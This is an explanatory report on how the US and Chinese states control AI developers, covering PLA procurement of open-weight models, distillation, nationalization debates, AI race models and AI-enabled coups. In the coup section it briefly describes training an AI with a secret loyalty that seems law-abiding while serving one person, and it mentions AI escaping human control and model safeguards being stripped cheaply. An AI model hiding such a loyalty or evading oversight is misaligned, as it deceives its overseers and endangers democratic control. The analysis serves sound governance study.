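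Beijing has also begun to steer the release of models. Officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about possibly limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to a July 7, 2026, Reuters report summarized in Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model over the internet.

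The controls are still a draft, but companies already have to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Beijing now has a say over what the two companies release, though as far as is publicly known, it owns at most a very small stake in either.

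### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted contracts for anything that supported AI or autonomous systems, from language models to drones and training simulators. They identified 1,560 contract winners and looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two.

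| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Total known value | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors, which do not report state ownership, won about 48% of these contracts but only 26% of the known value. State-owned companies won about 26% of the contracts and 63% of the value. Their contract count is an estimate based on their average contract value and the 21% of their contracts that had no published value. The PLA seems willing to try new suppliers on small contracts while giving the large ones to companies it has used for decades.

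Companies classed as nontraditional can still have ties to the state. The study relied on what companies said about themselves, and it acknowledges that many probably have hidden or informal ties. Sichuan Tengden, for example, counts as nontraditional, although a former designer at a state aircraft institute founded it in 2016 and two regional governments invested in it. It later sold the PLA a combat drone, one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied a complete weapon.

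Each contract notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so success rates based on the notices can be too high. A company that usually came fourth would have most of its losing bids left out, and its success rate would look much better than it was. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of their recorded bids and state-owned companies won 63%, but these similar rates don't necessarily mean that the two groups compete on equal terms.

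Public notices leave out classified contracts, which probably include much of the most important work. The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars on its military every year. An award notice also can't show whether the product worked, whether any unit used it, or whether fusion caused the award. Chinese companies might have won the same contracts because they had become good at AI.

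*China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, found that the PLA has requested tools that combine sensor data and advise commanders in every domain of warfare. The Decoder reported that many of the requests set short deadlines for fairly cheap trials. This approach resembles the Pentagon's effort to experiment faster with commercial models.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and the army

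PLA tenders name Chinese language models. Reuters found a dozen tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Two later investigations found more. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on three years of procurement documents. A November report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees cites records described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

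| Date of request | Models | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Work on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Research on radar-type and infrared signals, using 16 banned Nvidia H100 chips | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight path analysis and comparing images | McFaul and Bresnick |
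| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents without internet access | IANS |

These documents record what military units wanted to buy. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into military tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that mainly uses Huawei chips. The company can install DeepSeek's published weights on a military network without DeepSeek's involvement.

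Some Chinese military researchers praise DeepSeek for running on modest hardware, but others found that its R1 model was too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes recommended overly aggressive targets. They also complained that tests had used too few examples to support firm conclusions. Critics of the Pentagon's use of commercial models have made similar complaints.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese defense ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a developer that publishes its weights may not know who is running them, or it might be doing military work that it can't discuss.

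American officials have made stronger allegations about direct help. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The House chairmen reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had only "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and they did not say what the visitors discussed. Zhipu was already on the US trade blacklist. China's commerce ministry "firmly opposes" US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

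### Why companies give their models away

Training a frontier open-weight model costs about $200 million, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution. Publishing the weights lets customers use the model without paying the company that trained it.

One explanation for open release is the shortage of chips. In a hypothetical case, 100 companies want to use a model, but its developer has enough chips to serve only 20. If it keeps the model closed, 20 companies pay and 80 go elsewhere. If it releases the weights, perhaps 15 still pay for the developer's own service and 85 run the model on other chips. The developer loses five customers but gains 80 users who may adapt their software to its models and pay for something later. The blog post *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* argues that open release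 lets a developer with less compute gain an advantage in distribution.

Price also attracts users. Cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, Mozilla's technology chief told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Customers can also keep their data on their own servers. No government can remotely switch off a model they have already downloaded, which became a stronger selling point after Washington restricted Fable.

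The Chinese government encourages the open release of AI models. In July 2026, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that state support was only one reason China's open models succeeded, and that this support may not last.

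The strategy has brought in many users but not necessarily much money. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers for customer support. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the House investigators they had never paid a Chinese model developer. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

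This pressure could end the free releases. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* doubts that the state will spend the billions needed to keep them going. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues instead that open release has too many political advantages for the party to give up. Developers could also compromise by publishing older or smaller models and charging for the best ones.

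### When any army can download the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control which militaries use the model. Moonshot couldn't stop the PLA from using Kimi K3, and the Chinese government couldn't stop Taiwan's armed forces from using it either.

An army can run a model as large as Kimi K3 on fairly little hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so ten chips could store the weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave enough spare memory to run the model. Serving thousands of staff at once would take many more servers, but a single headquarters could start with a small purchase.

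These models are also close to the frontier. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. By November the House Homeland Security Committee was warning that the United States could no longer assume it had a safe six-month lead in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. The committee also found that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance.

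A lag of a few months may matter less to an army than the time it needs to install a model. Suppose an American company releases a closed model in January, and a Chinese company publishes an equally good open-weight one in April. If the Pentagon needed seven months to get the American model working on classified networks, about as long as it took to replace Claude, and a PLA unit needed four months to install the Chinese model, both would have their models in August. Nobody outside the PLA knows how long it actually takes to install one. The US government can also see some models before their release, so its lead may be longer than the gap between release dates.

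Open release also helps attackers outside the military. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that anyone can strip out the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Its report also cites an attack on South Korean banks in which the hacker reportedly used a Chinese testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

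The committee compares the spread of Chinese models in American companies to that of Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. The models would also be hard to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. The comparison is weaker on control, because a model on Airbnb's American servers does not have to send anything to China and will keep running if Alibaba objects. The remaining dangers are flaws or biases that testing misses, and reliance on Chinese developers for the next version.

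The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. Excluding Chinese models seems sensible for systems where a hidden flaw could be disastrous. A ban on ordinary business use would be harder to justify, at least until American developers offer models that are as cheap.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers have also learned from American models without having their weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Ten million answers at two cents each would cost $200,000, a thousandth of the estimated $200 million cost of training a frontier model. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start with.

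The practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an "industrial scale". *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers.

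The committee also concludes that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. But copying is unlikely to explain all of that progress. In July, Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for website coding, which would be difficult if Moonshot had only copied answers from American models. However, one ranking is weak evidence of a model's other abilities.

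Military researchers also use distillation. Researchers linked to the PLA used OpenAI and Anthropic models to help train Chinese systems, according to The News International's *Chinese military researchers are using US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it only partly, because each answer the developer sells reveals some of what the model can do.

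Anthropic has made distillation harder by preventing users from changing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Stricter account checks would also help, but would slow down honest customers. As of October, the US government had not blacklisted any company for distillation.

### More capability, or more authority on paper?

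| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| How the military gets leading models | Contracts with their developers | Often through other companies that install open-weight models |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes, at a cost, as Anthropic did | No public refusal is known, and open weights make refusal pointless |
| State ownership of developers | Under discussion | Small stakes, including voting shares in DeepSeek |
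| Documented use in war | Venezuela and Iran | None found in these records |

Beijing has much more formal authority over its developers than Washington has, but the Pentagon appears to work more closely with the companies that train the best models. OpenAI agreed to send engineers to help military staff, and Claude and Grok have run in software that helps officers choose targets. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese developers were deeply involved with their country's military industry, though it published this before the House chairmen reported the visits to Zhipu.

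This comparison favors the United States partly because more information about its system becomes public. Lawsuits, congressional hearings and records requests have revealed details of American contracts of a kind that China would keep secret. The PLA may have similar arrangements that outsiders have not found.

Public evidence suggests that fusion has increased Beijing's authority more than its military capability. The PLA has access to good language models mainly because private companies release them to compete for users, and any other army could use the same releases. Fusion has brought in more suppliers, but state-owned companies still dominate large contracts.

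That authority could become much more useful in a war over Taiwan, when Beijing could requisition data centers and order developers to help. It would also matter more if China stopped publishing its best models, because the PLA could still use them while foreign armies could no longer download them.

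## The arguments for one state-led project, many rival firms or shared control

The Chinese government has gained influence over private AI developers without buying them. Americans disagree about how far the US government will and should go in the same direction. Some predict or want a single government project, some want many companies to compete, and some expect the government to tighten its control over private companies gradually.

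Predictions and recommendations need different evidence. A government takeover of AI could be likely and still be a bad idea, and Congress might not act on a good argument for a takeover. Much of the debate is about future systems such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI.

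### The case for a single government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government project. In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, he expected the US government to be running a version of the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". If that is right, a government would be unlikely to leave its development to a start-up. Aschenbrenner also thought the United States should develop superintelligence first, so he was recommending a government project as well as predicting one.

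As of December 2026, the government has taken some steps toward a single state-led project. The Pentagon wants its own data centers, and the NSA decides which new models count as especially dangerous. But the government still buys models from several competing companies, and its published plans would not merge them.

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

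Security is probably the best argument for a single state-led project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found companies might be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign governments without the state's help. A single project could also slow down to fix a problem without losing customers to an American competitor.

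Some on the American left want nationalization because they distrust the present owners. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take them without paying. He argues that a few wealthy owners control a dangerous technology, expect it to eliminate many office jobs and are making it part of the national security system. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

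The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman proposes using, does not give the president ownership of companies. Taking them without payment would also conflict with the Constitution, which requires "just compensation" for private property. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a less direct method, in which the president uses the Act to take over most of the compute needed for frontier training. Companies would keep their shares and offices but could no longer train new models. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this.

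Nationalization would also give the technology to the security agencies that worry Ackerman. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance in 2026 because the Pentagon didn't own the company.

### The case for competition

Adam Thierer makes the opposite recommendation in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that societies find out which ideas work through competition, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies deserved support and which uses of AI were desirable. He objects to government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals as well as full ownership, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

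The history of microchips gives this argument mixed support. In its VHSIC program, the Pentagon backed chips that few weapons used, but its earlier second-source rule brought more manufacturers into the market. State involvement can therefore increase competition if the state insists on several suppliers. Competition also does little for people harmed by a product they never bought, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with AI. Thierer would leave such problems to general rules, so his case depends on Congress writing good ones.

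Competition may also make a country more powerful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI adds to national power mainly by spreading through the economy, so using it widely matters more than inventing it first. Suppose country A has the best model, which makes each company that uses it 10% more productive, but only a fifth of A's companies use it. Country B's model raises productivity by 8%, but half of B's companies use it. If all the companies are the same size, A's economy gains 2% and B's gains 4%.

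Ding and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how suddenly AI will improve. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on an article by Ding and Allan Dafoe, explain that if progress is gradual, its benefits will cross borders and a country can stay competitive without having the best system. In that case, no project would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. If AI's abilities jump within months, widespread use may come too late to matter. Some military tasks also depend more on having the best model than on widespread use. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released to anyone.

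### Soft nationalization and its stages

The soft nationalization thesis is a prediction that the US government will gain control of AI developers gradually, through contracts, rules and pressure, and will take them over only as a last resort. People who expect this do not necessarily want it. They think full ownership would be expensive and would slow research, and that the government can get most of what it needs without it. Buying Anthropic alone at its May 2026 valuation would cost two-thirds as much as the Pentagon's entire budget request for fiscal 2027.

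The government could use a different combination of measures for each problem. If foreign governments were hiring away top researchers, it could restrict travel and fund joint research. If China made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons, it could require security clearances, put its representatives on company boards and make developers work on military projects.

This pressure would build in three stages, according to jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by a former engineer at a frontier developer. All three have some parallel in the events of 2026:

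| Stage | What the government gets | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An existing model on the government's terms | "All lawful uses" clauses in Pentagon contracts |
| Direction | Changes to how the model behaves | The stricter classifier that Anthropic trained with officials to get Fable back on sale |
| Control | A say over the company's leaders | None known, though officials have discussed buying shares |

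The essay warns that a government could destroy what it was trying to control. In its imagined scenario, officials force Anthropic to retrain Claude without certain refusals. The company obeys, but a few senior researchers leave and the rest work less hard. Investors worry about further government demands, so the company struggles to pay for the compute it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats. By then customers have moved to better models, and the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

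Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly after the Pentagon's ban, but nobody forced the company to retrain Claude for the Pentagon, which would have been the worst outcome in this scenario.

Researchers may also lose leverage. If AI does more of the work of building AI, a developer will depend less on people who can quit and more on a few executives, whom a government can pressure or replace. For this reason, jhallard thinks the most likely long-term outcome is that the government simply waits. The essay's other possible outcomes are that a favored national champion slows down without competition, that several companies compete to please officials, and that researchers and investors move abroad.

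The soft nationalization thesis has fitted events in 2026 better than the prediction of a single project, but it is much harder to disprove because almost any new contract or rule could count as evidence for it. A stricter test is whether the government's control keeps growing. The evidence for that is mixed, since officials soon lifted the Fable restriction and the courts split over the measures against Anthropic.

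### A model of an AI race

Those who want fewer developers often argue that competition makes developers careless. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this idea, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

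A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se. But if the team was going to win anyway, it has only added d to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

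se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Lowering safety by 0.01 then raises a team's expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 by improving its chance of winning, and reduces it by the same amount by making its own AI more dangerous. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

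The paper also has formulas for teams that know more. With µ = 1, they give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the risk because a team that finds out it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. More teams usually increase it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, at µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the winner of a larger group is less likely to be a weak team that has gambled.

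Merging American developers into one project, which these results seem to favor, could also make China more hostile. If four American teams merged into one, leaving one American and one Chinese team, and enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk would fall from 60% to 50% when nobody knew any team's capability. If everyone knew every team's capability, the risk would stay at 67%.

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, both hold back out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible.

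Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, but by only 5% if both hold back to keep pace with safety research. Both firms are better off holding back if racing together carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. But one firm might still gain by racing while the other holds back, so agreement is not guaranteed.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, which reverses the earlier model's result that ignorance makes the race safer. A firm that hides its progress can build a large lead before its rival responds. The newer model is closer to the present industry, in which developers constantly adjust their plans and keep their strongest systems private. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competitors supported him. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, a promise to slow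 down would be easier to keep if the companies disclosed what their internal systems could do.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence imply that the race is too dangerous to run. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

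If both assumptions are true, an American project would threaten China's survival, since it might make China's nuclear weapons useless. China would have a reason to attack the data centers before the project was complete. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the technology, didn't notice the project or expected to win. If China didn't understand the technology, there would be no race to win. Hiding such large data centers would be very difficult. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

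The developers might also lose control of the system. To give one country a decisive advantage, the AI would have to improve so quickly that other countries couldn't catch up, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge would have as much of an advantage over Congress and the courts as over foreign armies, so a race meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

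The paper concludes that each country would prefer mutual restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to. These are its illustrative payoffs:

| | Payoff to the United States | Payoff to China |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2 | 0 |
| Only China races | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is better when

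10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence.

That result depends heavily on what winning is worth. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, holding back would make sense only if a country were more than 50% sure the other would too. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other country did. Aschenbrenner's supporters could argue that a democratic victory is worth 12.

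Katzke and Futerman can defend the low number only if the dangers of winning are severe. War is the most doubtful of these dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also oppose a race in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

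These objections also weaken the case for a race. If nuclear weapons still deter an attack after a rival builds superintelligence, a country that comes second will be worse off but can survive. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash program to build it first could start a race.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI spreads so quickly between countries that giving up safety rules gives a country only a brief advantage. Chinese open-weight models follow American ones within months, which supports this, although unreleased American models may be further ahead than the public comparison shows.

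The Manhattan Trap is therefore a good reply to people who believe that AI will bring a sudden and total victory. Katzke and Futerman accept that its argument does not apply to a government that only wants better logistics software and a strong AI industry.

### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess is that a single project would be worse, but they are very uncertain.

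| | Why one project might be better | Why several might be better |
|---|---|---|
| Race among Western developers | No Western rival to beat | Companies also compete to look responsible and to expose each other's faults |
| Race with China | Shared compute could lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause | China might speed up in response, and a large project could become bureaucratic |
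| Security | More resources and fewer organizations to protect | A single project would attract more serious attacks |
| Power | One set of rules to enforce | More independent groups with advanced AI |

Merging projects could make the theft of model weights more or less likely. Suppose that China has a 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of three independent projects. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project with the same protection would reduce this to 10%. But if China tried much harder against the single project and had a 30% chance of success, the merger would have made theft more likely. The government could also protect several companies by setting strict security standards or providing the security itself.

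The main reason given for preferring several projects is that a single project could concentrate power. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good AI cheaply, so more people can use it, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself. The government could require that project to license its models to many companies, but officials could later withdraw the requirement. Competing companies can't stop serving customers as easily, because they need them to survive.

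Hadshar and Davidson reject the argument that the rising cost of training makes a single project inevitable. If AGI cost $100 billion to develop and brought in $300 billion, two developers could each pay that cost, split the revenue equally and still make a profit. One developer might still get far ahead of the others, especially if its AI was improving itself. They suggest requiring such a leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models it trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best.

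Their judgment rests partly on their view that the risk of AI escaping human control is below 10%. Someone who put the risk at 50% might accept more concentrated power if it meant the developer could stop. However, a government that had built the project to beat China might find it politically impossible to stop.

### How AI could help a few people seize a state

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally usually needs many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do these people's work, the plotters would need far fewer of them. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar returned to this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought.

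A single project would make a coup easier. Its leaders could keep the most capable AI for themselves, because no Western competitor would have anything similar. They could also give the AI a secret loyalty, training it to seem obedient to the law while it served one person. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this loyalty, since few experts would work anywhere else. And the project would probably be so close to the president that neither could easily restrain the other.

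Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a government project, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Auditors would report separately from the managers they checked. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have a plan in case insiders tried to take it over.

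Safeguards on a single project are difficult to enforce. A board can fire a director, but it may be unable to remove one whose AI already controls the computers and weapons the board would need to enforce its decision. The safeguards would have to work early, while people could still shut the system down. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan for a single project that seemed strong enough.

Several companies would provide more protection, but only if they were independent. If they all ran their models on the same government-controlled chips, or one was far ahead of the others, contracting with several would add little protection. A company's leaders could also attempt a coup. The courts and Congress therefore still need ways to check what the models will do and whom they will obey.

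### Why nuclear comparisons can mislead

Gibbons finds one nuclear comparison useful, between an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company, who can make a decision that affects millions of people. Giving one person so much responsibility is dangerous in both cases.

But releasing a model is very different from launching a missile, which does its damage within the hour. A model does harm later, when some of its users choose to attack a network or spread false information, and most users will do neither. Nothing in the nuclear field resembles the public release of a technology that anyone can use and improve.

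A rival's AI is also harder to assess than its missiles. During the Cold War, each side could estimate how many missiles the other had. Tests of AI give only a rough idea of what a model can do, and copies of it take up no visible space. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could each believe they had the stronger AI and expect to win a war.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also misleading about funding. The atomic bomb had one buyer, but AI has many customers, so a government project would have to take over the industry that serves them or give up the savings from sharing costs with them. Spies also gave some of the Manhattan Project's results to the Soviet Union, so secrecy didn't fully protect it.

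### Could inspectors separate military from civilian AI?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control agreements are easiest to enforce when inspectors can tell military and civilian versions of a technology apart, and when the technology is not spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more if the versions look alike, and they will see other secrets as well if the technology is widespread.

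AI does badly on both counts, since the same chips and weights can serve a hospital or an army. To find out which they serve, an inspector would have to read prompts and outputs, and no army would allow that.

Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement could cover only the development of superintelligence. Developing it would require enormous data centers, which satellites can see, and few ordinary businesses would need ones that large. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices in the chips could provide further evidence. They recommend keeping the largest training sites apart from computers that do military work, so inspectors could enter without learning military secrets.

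This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024. OpenAI plans to use its 8 GW in Ohio both to train frontier models and to serve ordinary customers, so a huge site is no longer evidence of a secret project. The Army's plan for commercial data centers on its bases would also put military and civilian work in the same place. Size limits could fail if developers learned to train one model across many sites. Ten data centers with 10,000 chips each might then match one with 100,000, and each would look unremarkable.

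With licensing, a government doesn't need to identify a model's purpose. It could require permission to train any model that uses more than a certain amount of compute, or to release one with dangerous abilities, whether the customer was a bank or an army. Hadshar and Davidson suggest something similar to keep companies from racing carelessly. But a government may exempt its own military projects. If the United States and China both did so, licensing would restrain only the companies.

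An international body could apply the same rules to governments. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want countries to build the means to monitor chips and stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. They rated the risks of four possible arrangements:

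| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their own judgment and assumed that each arrangement avoids failing at the start. A halt is the hardest to achieve, as they acknowledge, so its low scores matter less if countries are unlikely to agree to it. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI.

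Governments could instead develop AGI together, an idea explored in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). One version is modeled on Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, and would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure. The United States could lead the coalition and have more votes than other members, which might persuade it to join but would also give China a reason to stay out.

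Military and civilian AI might also separate without any treaty. Grogan (2026) predicts in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that classified AI will permanently diverge from commercial AI as governments train it on different data and under different rules. Grogan expects open-weight models to help this split happen, because a state that holds the weights does not need a company's permission. So far the Pentagon has mostly done the opposite, putting commercial models on its classified networks and replacing them as better ones go on sale.
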